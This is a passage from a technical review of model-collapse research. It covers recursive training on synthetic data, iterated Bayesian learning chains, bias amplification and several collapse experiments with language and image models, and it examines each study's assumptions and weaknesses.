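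This guarantee is weaker than the press release suggests. The single data point has to arrive in every generation, not just once in the history of a lineage. The guarantee can also hold when the models are inaccurate. For a list of two equally common words and m = 1, the formula gives the same flat distribution as before, with every frequency equally likely. The list model's approximate result for diversity, 2m/(2m + 1), also follows from the formula.

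In one of their simulations, each data point was a row of ten tiny magnets, or spins, each pointing up or down. The model had a single weight, which set how often spins pointed up. Every generation had 50 generated data points and one outside data point, which had two spins up and eight down. Over ten million generations, the weights followed the predicted distribution. The outside data point was quite informative because all ten of its spins helped estimate the same weight. By the formula, it preserved as much diversity as ten fresh examples would in the two-word list. If the outside data point always had all ten spins up, no finite c would exist, and the loop would still collapse.

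The paper also examines priors, which favour some weights before training. Regularisation, a common technique that discourages extreme weights, works in the same way. In the spin model, a prior can prevent collapse even without outside data. The loop then keeps its variety, but its equilibrium is proportional to the square of the prior and contains no information about the original data. In the Poisson example, the prior the paper uses does not help, and the model's mean still falls to zero unless outside data arrive.

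Jangjoo and colleagues write that the effect of priors and outside data depends on the model, the prior and the outside source, which is hard to reconcile with "in all cases". King's College London reports similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and hopes to test more complex models. In *Lost in Retraining*, an article for ICTP, Foffano notes that exponential families differ from realistic neural networks. The study therefore gives good support to the counting rule in simple models, but it does not show that one document would protect a language model.

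### Reusing the same real data

A developer may have only one real dataset and reuse it in every generation. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, give a precise condition under which such a loop is stable. Each model trains on the whole real dataset plus some output from its predecessor, whose weights it also inherits. The condition is:

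λ · (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | Number of synthetic examples for each real one |
| ε | Distance between the real data and the best model that the chosen architecture can represent |
| α | How sharply the fit to the real data worsens as the weights move away from their best values |
| L | How much that sharpness can differ between one data point and another nearby |

If the architecture can represent the real data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition becomes λ < 1/2, so synthetic examples must make up less than a third of the training set. If the architecture can't, even the best model's output differs from the real data, and the ratio Lε/α measures the effect of this difference relative to how strongly the real data constrain the weights. When the ratio is one, λ must be below 1/4, so synthetic examples must make up less than a fifth of the training set.

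The theorem assumes unlimited samples and a first model whose weights are already close to the best ones. Under these assumptions, later models converge to the best weights. If r is the left-hand side of the condition, each generation multiplies the remaining distance by at most r/(1 − r) in the long run. With ε = 0 and λ = 1/4, this bound is one third.

Finite samples introduce a new error in each generation, but the loop keeps shrinking the old ones. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the models then stay in a neighbourhood of the best weights, and that this neighbourhood is smaller when the samples are larger. The proof also assumes that a large enough sample brings the trained weights as close as desired to the ideal ones, apart from a small optimisation error. They describe this assumption as relatively strong.

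The condition is sufficient for stability, but Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether anything like it is necessary. The example of a bell curve with a known variance suggests that it is stricter than necessary. With unlimited samples, each new mean is a weighted average of the real mean and the previous one, so each generation multiplies the distance from the real mean by λ/(1 + λ). Even with ten synthetic examples for every real one (λ = 10), this factor is 0.91, and the mean still converges to its real value. Failing the condition therefore doesn't imply that a laboratory's training loop will collapse.

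Their experiments with image models gave similar results. Training only on generated images made every model diverge. A model called EDM, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, remained stable at every mixture they tried, up to equal numbers of real and generated images. On 70,000 photographs of faces, the same kind of model was stable only when λ was below about 0.5.

Bertrand and colleagues contrast their result with that of Alemohammad and colleagues, whose experiments suggested that a loop needs fresh real data. A fixed dataset can keep a model close to its first version, but unlike fresh data, it can never supply later generations with a rare item that it lacks.

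### How errors build up in diffusion models

The theory has become more specific for diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) study a loop in which a fraction *a* of each training set is fresh real data and the rest comes from the previous model.

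They measure the distance D between a model and the real data with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative differences between two distributions. Adding the fresh data shrinks each difference by a factor of 1 − a, so D shrinks by (1 − a)². Training then adds a new error, e. Roughly:

new D ≈ (1 − a)² · old D + e

An error made k generations ago therefore counts (1 − a)^(2k) as much as a new one. If every generation adds the same error e, D settles at about e / (1 − (1 − a)²).

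| Share of fresh data | Weight of an error ten generations old | Long-run distance D |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 5.3 e |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 1.3 e |
| 90% | practically zero | 1.01 e |

Khelifa and colleagues prove this pattern only up to constant factors, so the last column shows a trend, not a precise forecast. They also assume that nearly every generation makes only small errors, which can require a sample that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data. D cannot go to zero if the errors never fall below some fixed size, but it stays bounded if they shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite.

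In one set of experiments, a model repeatedly learned a mixture of bell curves in ten dimensions. After 20 generations with 10% fresh data, its output had spread far beyond the original clusters. With 50% it had spread moderately, and with 90% it was stable.

The share of fresh data matters in this theory, whereas only the count matters in the list model, because the two make different assumptions about the error. In the list model, all of the error e comes from drift and is proportional to 1/n. When the fresh share a is small, D is about e/(2a), and a is about m/n, so n cancels and D depends only on m, the number of fresh examples. But a neural network also adds learner bias, for which e stays roughly constant as the sample grows, so a fixed number of fresh examples gives less protection as the training set grows. A laboratory can therefore rely on a fixed count to limit sampling drift,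 but it needs a substantial share of real data to limit its models' systematic errors.

### The limit that truncation produces

Diffusion models become numerically unstable during the last steps of removing noise, so developers stop the process slightly early, at a truncation time t₀ above zero. This introduces a systematic error that is simple enough to follow to its limit. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) study the effect of this error alone, assuming that every model learns its training data perfectly and has unlimited samples.

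Stopping early leaves a little noise in each image. In mathematical terms, it multiplies each value by exp(−t₀/2) and adds random noise with variance 1 − exp(−t₀). The next generation learns this noise as part of the data and then adds its own. The loop converges to a single limiting distribution, whatever its starting point:

limit = a · (data smoothed once) + a(1 − a) · (data smoothed twice) + a(1 − a)² · (data smoothed three times) + …

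The mixture reflects the history of the training data. A share a of the latest training set was fresh, so that part has gone through the process once. Older material has gone through it more times, and the average is 1/a, or ten when 10% of the data are fresh.

Borkar's average equals the original data because each of his models fits its sample exactly. Truncation introduces a bias, so here the limit differs from the real data for any fresh share below 100%, unless the real data are pure Gaussian noise. The limit approaches pure noise as the fresh share approaches zero, and it approaches the real data as t₀ approaches zero.

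The distribution's fine detail weakens most. Khelifa and colleagues split the distribution into components of increasing order, from broad features such as the mean and variance at low orders to fine detail at high orders. With 10% fresh data and t₀ = 0.01, their formula implies that a component of order 2 keeps about 91% of its strength, while one of order 20 keeps about 49%.

Coarser features can disappear too if truncation is severe. Suppose the real data have two peaks, at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With t₀ = 0.1, the peaks merge after 15 rounds of smoothing, and with 10% fresh data, about a fifth of the model's output comes from data smoothed more than 15 times. With t₀ = 0.001, the peaks would take more than 1,500 rounds to merge, and almost none of the output comes from data smoothed that many times. Truncation alone can therefore do very little damage if t₀ is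 small enough.

Khelifa and colleagues propose shortening t₀ from one generation to the next. They prove that if t₀ approaches zero and the models learn perfectly, the accumulated smoothing eventually disappears. With small learning errors and a fixed t₀, the models stay within some distance of the predicted limit.

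## Finding the equilibrium when the learner has a bias

A closed loop can settle into an equilibrium without fresh real data if its learners are biased toward some patterns over others. The theory of how this happens comes from research on human language. People learn to speak from others who learned the same way, so a language passes along a chain of learners, each of whom can change it slightly, in a process called iterated learning. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such a chain ends up if every learner follows the rules of probability.

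### Learners who sample

Each learner in their model chooses between hypotheses, such as possible grammars. It begins with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis h before it sees any data. It then sees data d from the previous learner and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

The result is called the posterior. The learner draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior, so it adopts a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.7 in 70% of cases. It then uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner, which has the same prior.

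Griffiths and Kalish prove that the stationary distribution of this chain is the prior. After enough generations, the probability that a learner holds a hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

To see why, suppose one learner's hypothesis is a random draw from the prior. The hypothesis and the data it produces then follow the joint distribution P(d | h) · P(h). The next learner keeps the data and replaces the hypothesis with a fresh draw from P(h | d). This leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the new hypothesis is again a draw from the prior.

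Statisticians use the same alternation, drawing h given d and then d given h, in Gibbs sampling. Results about Gibbs samplers show that the chain also approaches the prior from other starting points. Intuitively, this happens because the prior acts in every generation, while the first learner's data enter the chain only once.

However, the chain must be able to move between hypotheses. If two grammars never produce the same sentence and speakers never make mistakes, each grammar is an absorbing state, and every learner uses the same grammar as the first.

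### Two hypotheses and one symbol

In a small example, hypothesis 1 emits the symbol A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and hypothesis 2 does the reverse. Each learner has a prior of 0.6 for hypothesis 1 and sees one symbol. By Bayes' rule, its posterior for hypothesis 1 is 0.54/0.58 = 0.931 after an A and 0.06/0.42 = 0.143 after a B.

The probability that the next learner adopts hypothesis 1 depends on its teacher's hypothesis:

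from hypothesis 1: 0.9 × 0.931 + 0.1 × 0.143 = 0.852

from hypothesis 2: 0.1 × 0.931 + 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.222

The equilibrium probability x of hypothesis 1 therefore satisfies x = 0.852x + 0.222(1 − x). The solution is x = 0.6, which is the prior.

Each generation multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 0.852 − 0.222 = 0.63. If the first learner holds hypothesis 2, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis 1 is 22% after one generation, 54% after five and 59% after ten.

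Convergence is slower when each learner sees more data. With two symbols per learner, the distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by 0.78 each generation. With ten, the factor is about 0.998, and the distance takes about 330 generations to halve. The equilibrium is still 0.6, but a laboratory experiment that runs for only ten generations would show almost no movement towards it.

The result also assumes that all of a learner's data come from one teacher. If each learner in a large population instead sees one symbol from each of two teachers but treats both as coming from the same teacher, the share of learners holding hypothesis 1 settles at about 0.71 rather than 0.6. Scraped web text comes from many models, so it resembles this case more than it resembles a single chain.

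### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

A learner could instead always pick the hypothesis with the highest posterior. With a prior of 0.6 and one symbol, it picks hypothesis 1 after an A and hypothesis 2 after a B. The transition probabilities to hypothesis 1 become 0.9 from hypothesis 1 and 0.1 from hypothesis 2, so the equilibrium is 0.5 and no longer reflects the learners' bias.

With a prior of 0.95, the posterior for hypothesis 1 is still 0.68 after a B. Every learner therefore picks hypothesis 1, and the equilibrium is 1.

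| Prior for hypothesis 1 | Symbols per learner | Equilibrium if learners sample | Equilibrium if learners pick the most probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.51 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.95 |

The last two rows show how a learner's weak bias can become a strong bias in the chain. When a learner sees one A and one B, the evidence is balanced, so even a slight preference decides which hypothesis it chooses. The chain therefore leaves hypothesis 1 only after two Bs, which has a probability of 1%, but leaves hypothesis 2 with a probability of 19%. Griffiths and Kalish find the same effect when two languages overlap. If the languages agree on half of all objects and speakers make errors 5% of the time, then by their formula the chain spends about 95% of its time in the favoured language, for any prior on that language between 0.5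 and 0.95.

A strong habit in a late generation is therefore poor evidence of a strong bias in the learner. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* similarly argues that weak learning biases may be enough to produce nearly universal features in human languages.

The selection rule also explains a difference from the previous section, where Jangjoo and colleagues found an equilibrium proportional to the square of the prior. That equilibrium arises when models with continuous weights pick the most probable weights. A learner that samples instead adds randomness, which roughly doubles the noise in each generation and so halves the prior's influence relative to that noise.

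It is not obvious which rule describes a neural network. Griffiths and Kalish write that gradient descent, the usual training method, can be seen as picking the most probable hypothesis, but this view does not specify the network's prior. Developers can also change a trained model's output through its sampling settings.

### Language models that learn from their own examples

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply the theory to language models. They add a step between learning and teaching in which a task or an outside check rules out some hypotheses. Their main proposition is that if learners pick the most probable hypothesis, then after enough generations all the probability ends up on one hypothesis, at a peak of the prior among those not ruled out.

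This cannot be true of every such learner, because in the example with a prior of 0.6 and one symbol, the chain never stops switching between its two hypotheses. Griffiths and Kalish conclude only that, for this rule, the equilibrium is roughly centred on the peak of the prior, with some spread around it.

Ren and colleagues tested their predictions in three settings. In one, a model saw which objects switched on a light, guessed the rule and wrote new examples for the next round. A rule labelled each of five objects "on", "off" or "undetermined", so 243 rules were possible. Over successive rounds, the model's probability concentrated on very few of them.

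They then introduced a bias, at six different strengths, by naming one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. At five of the six strengths, the model became almost certain that the screen was "off" when the examples gave only weak evidence about the rule. Stronger evidence slowed this change.

The chains stayed more consistent with the original examples when a program checked each proposed rule against them. With this check, the final rules correctly predicted an average of 6.5 to 7.7 of the eight examples, depending on the model, compared with 4.8 to 6.4 without it.

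In another experiment, a model invented acronyms from 20 starting examples and produced 20 more in each round. Ren and colleagues counted an acronym as easy if it was among the 60,000 most common English words. When between four and ten of the starting examples were easy, more than 90% of the final ones were. When only two were easy, the final share was 44% and varied widely between runs. The preference for common words grew in every case, but the starting examples still affected the final share.

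These two experiments passed examples through prompts, but the remaining one changed a model's weights. LLaMA-2-7B answered questions, another model ranked the answers by helpfulness, and training made LLaMA-2-7B more likely to give the preferred answers. Over repeated rounds, its answers became much longer than those of a model trained by a standard method without this repetition. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth.

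This is consistent with an amplified bias, but the source of the bias is unclear because the judge may also have favoured long answers. Each round also started from the previous round's weights, so the learners did not share the single fixed prior that the theory requires.

Bias amplification doesn't depend on model collapse. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) found that a right-leaning political bias in GPT-2 kept growing even when measures such as accumulating data reduced collapse. Keeping old data may therefore limit sampling drift without removing the learner's bias.

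### Reading a prior from a chain of prompts

If a chain of learners converges to their prior, researchers can run the chain to find that prior. Psychologists have done this with people, and Zhu and Griffiths (2024) did it with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In-context learning means a model uses information in its prompt without any change to its weights.

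To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, researchers gave it a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and used it in the next prompt. For each question, they ran 100 chains of 12 rounds. The chains took an estimated two rounds to converge for lifespans and 11 for film earnings.

The resulting priors looked similar to those of people, although for some tasks Zhu and Griffiths could only compare graphs by eye. They also used a prior from the chains to predict GPT-4's answers to separate questions about cause and effect. It predicted them better than a prior that treated all strengths of cause as equally likely, so the chains had found something real about the model, but the improvement was only modest. The correlation with GPT-4's answers was 0.86 rather than 0.85 for causes that produce an effect,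 and 0.79 rather than 0.72 for causes that prevent one.

The results for coin flips were stranger. GPT-4 saw ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. Its prediction set the coin's bias for the next ten flips. Most of the final predictions were close to all heads or all tails. Taken literally, this means GPT-4 expects most coins to be extremely biased. Earlier experiments with people had similar results.

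Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. Suppose a model repeats the proportion it sees, so that seven heads in ten flips become a prediction of 70 in 100. The chain is then the list model from earlier, with two items and n = 10. Sampling drift alone pushes it towards all heads or all tails and removes about 72% of the expected diversity in 12 rounds. A researcher could mistake this result for a prior.

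One proposed test is to change the starting value. A chain that samples from a posterior converges to the same distribution from any start, while a chain that copies proportions reaches all heads with a probability equal to the starting share of heads. On coin flips, the smaller gpt-4o-mini behaved like a chain that copies proportions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around one half heads from every start. The larger gpt-4o always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads. On lifespans, every model converged to much the same distribution from every start.

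Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4 itself, so we don't know which explanation applies to its coin flips. A chain can also pass their test without converging to the prior. If each learner picks the most probable hypothesis, the chain can still stop depending on its starting point, and in the two-hypothesis example it then settles at 0.5 when the prior is 0.6.

Zhu and Griffiths write that their method avoids model collapse because it involves no training. The method does avoid damaging the weights, but the coin-flip chains show that answers can lose variety through prompts alone, much as they can over a lineage of trained models.

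### Ten generations of fine-tuning

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested the theory with training that does change the weights. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and these continuations became the next generation's training data. Every generation started from the same base model, either LLaMA-2-7B or Mistral-7B, just as the learners in the theory share one prior. The runs lasted ten generations, with five repeats of each condition.

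The theory gave them five predictions. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B when nobody filtered its output:

| Prediction | Change by generation 10 |
|---|---|
| Rare sentence constructions disappear before common ones | The rarest quarter kept 32% of its variety, and the most common quarter kept 88% |
| Word forms become more regular | The regular share rose from 62% to 87% in English, from 48% to 70% in German and from 71% to 91% in Turkish |
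| Constructions that depend on context disappear before purely grammatical ones | They lasted 4.2 generations on average, against 8.7 |
| The match between sentence form and meaning becomes more systematic, then less | The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31 |
| The distribution of words narrows | The number of distinct words fell from 28,412 to 14,209 |

By generation 3, the model was writing "wringed" for "wrung", while "went" lasted much longer. Mistral-7B changed in similar ways, but somewhat more slowly.

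Ordinary accounts of model collapse also predict that rare items disappear and that the vocabulary shrinks. Guo and colleagues give most weight to the rise and fall in systematic structure because those accounts predict only a decline. But the early generations could have caused the rise just by removing irregularities from human text. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the experiment with artificial text that was already very regular. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. Such a small rise is weak evidence against the simpler explanation.

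Their comparison of filters is more convincing. When a larger model kept the 70% of passages that scored highest on tests of comprehension and consistency, the final score was 0.48. When they kept a random 70%, it was 0.33, almost the same as without a filter. The benefit therefore came from the choice of passages, not from having less data.

The evidence that the models' pattern of regularisation matches that of people is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract cites an R² of 0.94 for a close match to human data, but the graph of the comparison gives that figure as the fit of a curve to the models' own results. The slopes were still similar, at −8.0 for the models and −7.2 for people.

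Guo and colleagues call the 50,000 passages a bottleneck because a model can learn from its predecessor only through them. When they narrowed the bottleneck to 5,000 passages, the score for systematic structure peaked at generation 1 or 2 instead of 3. This agrees with the theory, in which less data per learner means faster change. They estimate that the main chain would need 25 to 30 generations to settle, while a curve they fitted to the rate of change suggests that it would be 95% of the way there by generation 17. Both figures are extrapolations, since they ran only ten generations.

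They also treat the sampling temperature as a kind of bottleneck, but besides limiting how much information passes, it favors likely words. Their usual setting of 0.8 does this by raising every next-word probability to the power 1.25. They also excluded the least likely words, which together made up about 5% of the probability. Doing both in every generation could account for part of the loss of rare constructions. At a temperature of 1.0 the changes were smaller, but even then 81% of English verb forms were regular by generation 10.

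The results also conflict with treating the models as exact Bayesian learners. According to the published procedure, the base model wrote the first synthetic passages before any fine-tuning, so they roughly show what its prior produces. In those passages, 64% of English verb forms were regular. Learners that sampled from an exact posterior would have stayed near 64%, because the prior is their equilibrium. Instead, the share rose to 87% over the chain, so the fine-tuning or the sampling settings must have added a bias beyond the prior.

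Guo and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning does not match Bayesian learning exactly in mathematical terms, but they suggest that the state at generation 10 can be read as the model's implicit prior. In this broader sense, the prior includes everything that pushes the chain in one direction. A laboratory can use the prior to forecast the equilibrium only if it can measure the prior separately from the chain.

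## Reading the experiments in which synthetic data replace real data

The theory so far depends on quantities that are hard to measure in a large model, such as its prior. Researchers can instead run the loop, but the result depends on how they set it up. When comparing such experiments, it helps to know which model, how much data and which sampling settings the researchers used, what they kept from earlier generations, how many generations they ran and what they measured.

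Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. Alemohammad and colleagues trained two image generators, StyleGAN2 and DDPM. These two studies, which first appeared in 2023, did the most to make collapse seem likely. Later experiments tested more closely what fails first. Shi, Wu and colleagues trained a small diffusion model for *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), and Keisha, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B for *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025).

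| Which model? | OPT-125M, 125 million weights | StyleGAN2 and DDPM | Diffusion model, 16 million weights | Gemma 3 1B, about a billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much data? | WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles | Photographs of faces, and handwritten digits | 1,024 to 32,768 small photographs | 8,000 blocks of 64 tokens from WikiText-2 |
| Which sampling settings? | Beam search, which favours likely text | Neutral, or biased towards quality | No guidance in the main runs | Random draws from the likeliest tokens |
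| What did they keep? | No real data, or a random 10% | No real data, a fixed real dataset, or fresh real data | No real data in the main runs | 75%, 50% or no real data |
| How many generations? | About 10 | 5 to 15 | About 20 | Up to 15 |
| Which main measure? | Perplexity on real text | Quality and diversity of images | Distance from each new image to the nearest training image | Accuracy on factual questions |

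### A language model that continues Wikipedia

In the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, the model read each 64-token block of WikiText-2 and generated the next 64 tokens. The next model trained on these continuations, which together made a synthetic dataset as large as the original. A model that made no errors would have reproduced the original articles.

The researchers then measured perplexity on real articles, where lower is better. OPT-125M scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real articles. For the runs that kept no original data, the paper describes a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This most naturally means that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, or by 40%, but that doesn't explain the earlier figure of 34. Schaeffer and colleagues, working from a graph in the 2023 version, write that perplexity rose, fell partway back and then levelled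 off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. On any of these readings, the later models still scored far better than the untuned one, so they had learned much of the task from synthetic text.

In the other runs, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. These models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained data may not explain the whole difference.

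Shumailov and colleagues also used the first fine-tuned model to measure how probable later models' text was. Over the generations, the first model gave a high probability to more of that text, but the later models also produced a growing tail of passages that the first model would almost never have written. For example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with a muddled passage on revival architecture, generation 5 with a long list of languages, and generation 9 with a list of jackrabbits by tail colour.

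Text generators often repeat phrases in this way, so the researchers tested whether the repetition caused the decline. They penalised repeated phrases, but the models then produced worse continuations, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

The sampling setting probably contributed to the shift towards likely text. Five-way beam search keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and outputs the highest-scoring one at the end. This strongly biases the output towards typical text, although Alemohammad and colleagues describe the experiment as having no sampling bias. That makes it hard to tell how much of the shift came from training on synthetic data and how much came from beam search.

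Real data also entered the "no original data" runs indirectly. The prompts came from the original articles, and the researchers used real validation text to choose the model that later generations were based on. They note that collapse could be more pronounced in practice. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixes one symbol in the theory section and does not affect these results.

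### Image generators and the cost of quality

Alemohammad and colleagues used three measures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, measures quality. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the generator's range, measures diversity.

The experiments also varied a sampling setting, λ. At λ = 1, the generator samples without favouring typical images, and as λ approaches zero, it produces only its most typical ones.

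The first loop was fully synthetic. With neutral sampling, precision and recall both fell. Generated faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation, and by generation 10 the digits were illegible. With λ at 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, precision was higher but recall fell faster. In another run, with λ at 0.8, the digits still looked real at generation 10, but the generator had narrowed to one version of each digit.

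This exchange is easy to calculate in the bell-curve loop, because λ multiplies the variance of the samples in each generation. At λ = 0.7, the average variance after five generations is 0.7⁵, or 17% of the original. The mean also drifts less. With 100 samples per generation, its root-mean-square distance from the start never exceeds about 0.15 original standard deviations, whereas under neutral sampling it reaches one original standard deviation after 100 generations.

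A developer who checked only the quality of individual pictures could easily think such a loop was healthy. But FID rose in all the fully synthetic runs, with or without the bias, so it did reflect the loss of diversity.

In the second loop, every model also trained on the same fixed set of real images. Quality and diversity fell more slowly, and the researchers concluded that fixed real data only delay an inevitable decline. This conclusion is strong given that the face experiment ran for about six generations and the rise in FID levelled off.

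The third loop added fresh real images in every generation. The digit generator trained each time on 2,000 of these and 2,000 synthetic images. One chain started from 2,000 real images and another from 3,000, and both reached the same FID, as the theory of stationary distributions predicts.

Adding some synthetic data can help in this third loop, because they carry information from real samples that earlier models saw. In simulations with bell curves and biased sampling, synthetic data helped up to a threshold and did harm beyond it, and a stronger bias lowered that threshold. With neutral sampling, synthetic data appeared to help at any amount, although Alemohammad and colleagues do not know whether this holds for other models. The tolerable ratio of synthetic to real data also shrank as the supply of real data grew, so developers with plenty of real data had less to gain.

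### How the belief in collapse spread and changed

Both papers used strong language. Shumailov and colleagues called the process inevitable even under almost ideal conditions, and Alemohammad and colleagues wrote that future models were "doomed" to lose quality or diversity without enough fresh real data. Rice University announced the image study under the title *Breaking MAD*, with the subtitle "Generative AI could break the internet". Schaeffer and colleagues quote the claim, from a 2023 *Scientific American* article, that AI-generated text "even in small quantities, eventually becomes poisonous to the model being trained".

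The language experiment doesn't support that last claim. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data, they found only minor degradation, even though most of the training text was still synthetic.

Later work showed that error need not grow without limit if developers keep their old data and add synthetic data to it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a version of this for models fitted by maximum likelihood. Under standard assumptions, these models avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, and the sample needs to grow only as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations. The paper also constructs cases where those assumptions don't hold and collapse comes arbitrarily quickly, even though maximum likelihood would recover the true distribution with enough real data.

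*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share approaches zero. According to Keisha and colleagues' summary of the result, even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

These two results are easier to reconcile if we separate sampling drift from learner bias. *Strong Model Collapse* studies synthetic data from a distribution that differs from the real one, and collecting more of the same data does not remove the difference. The positive result in *When Models Don't Collapse* is about models that would recover the true distribution with enough real data, so their errors come mainly from finite samples.

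Experiments with more generations have not settled whether diversity falls to zero or levels off. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* ran a loop for 50 generations and measured diversity by how many edits it takes to turn one output into another. Diversity fell by about 36% both with no fresh data and with 1% fresh data, and larger amounts of fresh data slowed the fall. The paper predicts that every loop will eventually reach zero diversity. But diversity would also fall for a while if it were going to level off above zero, and 50 generations may be too few to tell the difference.

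### Image models that begin to copy

Shi and colleagues argue that variance is a poor warning sign, because it usually takes a very large number of generations to disappear. They instead measured how far each generated image was from the nearest image in the model's training set, since short distances mean the model is copying.

Every model was trained from scratch, the first on a subset of CIFAR-10 and each later one on images generated by the model before it. Starting from 32,768 real photographs, the first models produced new images, but within several generations the models could only reproduce their training images. The score fell almost exponentially, and more slowly for larger datasets. Starting from 1,024 photographs, the models copied their training images from the first generation onwards.

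Over the generations, the training images formed many small clusters. The clusters spanned roughly the same range as before, so the variance fell only slightly, but neighbouring images became very close together within ten generations. The number of images stayed the same throughout each run, so a shrinking dataset cannot explain the copying. However, a dataset full of near-duplicates contains less information than its size suggests, and diffusion models tend to memorise when they have little to learn from.

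Shi and colleagues used entropy to estimate the information in each training set, calculating it from the distances between neighbouring images. Entropy had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the copying score, and the relationship was similar for every dataset size. They don't explain why entropy falls, but suggest that finite data, training and sampling errors, and model bias could all contribute.

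To test the idea, they chose training images that were far apart from one another. In runs that drew on all earlier data, this cut FID at generation 8 from 75.7 to 44.7. But the method also picked many more real images. On a dataset of faces, real images made up 65% of the selection, compared with 12.5% under random choice, so the extra real data may account for much of the improvement.

Another test avoids this problem because it used only generated images. Each model produced twice as many images as the original dataset contained, and its successor trained on some or all of them:

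| Share of generated images kept | FID |
|---|---|
| 20% | 56.0 |
| 40% | 44.7 |
| 60% | 40.0 |
| 80% | 38.2 |
| 100% | 49.5 |

Removing the most redundant fifth of the images worked better than keeping them all, but removing most of them left too little to learn from.

The copying also appeared when earlier data accumulated. Those runs lasted fewer than ten generations, so Shi and colleagues could not tell whether the score would fall to zero or level off.

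Images can still look good when this kind of failure occurs. With the smallest datasets, generated pictures looked no worse in later generations because they were nearly exact copies, but duplicates became common and parts of the original set disappeared.

### Fluent answers with wrong facts

Keisha and colleagues looked for a similar hidden failure in language models. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma on mixtures of real Wikipedia text and the previous model's continuations, making only half a pass over the data each time. They then tested the models on 100 questions in each of five subjects from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

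The researchers describe three stages. At first the model answers reliably. Next, it still answers confidently and in the right format, but more of its answers are wrong. Finally, it stops following the instructions and its accuracy falls to about the level of guessing. The second stage came late with 25% synthetic data and early with 100%, where the model went on to break down completely.

One question included a passage about Hernando Cortés and asked what had motivated the Spanish in America. With 25% synthetic data, the generation 4 model correctly chose the expansion of Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.945. By generation 6, the model had switched to escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.936. Its confidence had barely changed, so a user could not have detected the error from it. With 100% synthetic data, the model was producing incoherent text by generation 4.

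Some automatic measures also failed to detect the damage. In the fully synthetic run, the model's perplexity on its own text was stable between generations 5 and 10, while its perplexity on real text rose sharply. Late in the run, scores rose on an automatic check of whether answers agreed with the correct ones, because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with the correct answers.

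The prompt format also affected when accuracy broke down. On US history with 50% synthetic data, accuracy broke down by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, but held until about generation 8 when the prompt asked for a short answer. Testing with only one format can therefore give a wrong estimate of when the model loses a fact, because the model may retain the fact but fail to follow the prompt.

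Training on text about world religions slowed the decline in that subject from 0.84 to 0.05 percentage points per generation. Over 15 generations, the total loss would be about 0.8 points instead of 12.6. The test covered only the subject the model trained on, so it doesn't show whether other knowledge survived.

The study has several weaknesses. With 100 questions per subject, the standard error is up to five percentage points, so small changes between generations could be due to chance. Generation 0 was the same unmodified model in every condition, yet its published answer to the Cortés question is correct in two conditions and wrong in the third. The appendix also defines the synthetic share the opposite way from the main text, but the results make sense only under the main text's definition.

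A more serious problem is that the experiment had no condition with only real text. Repeatedly fine-tuning a chat model on encyclopedia articles could damage its ability to answer questions even if people wrote all the articles. The faster decline at higher synthetic shares suggests that synthetic text contributed, but we can't tell how much.

### How far the results apply

These experiments use far less data than pre-training does. WikiText-2 yields about 37,500 blocks of 64 tokens, or 2.4 million tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Sampling drift should remove common patterns far more slowly with that much data, but learner bias may not weaken in the same way. *Strong Model Collapse* predicts that larger models can degrade more than smaller ones, although this can reverse once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly.

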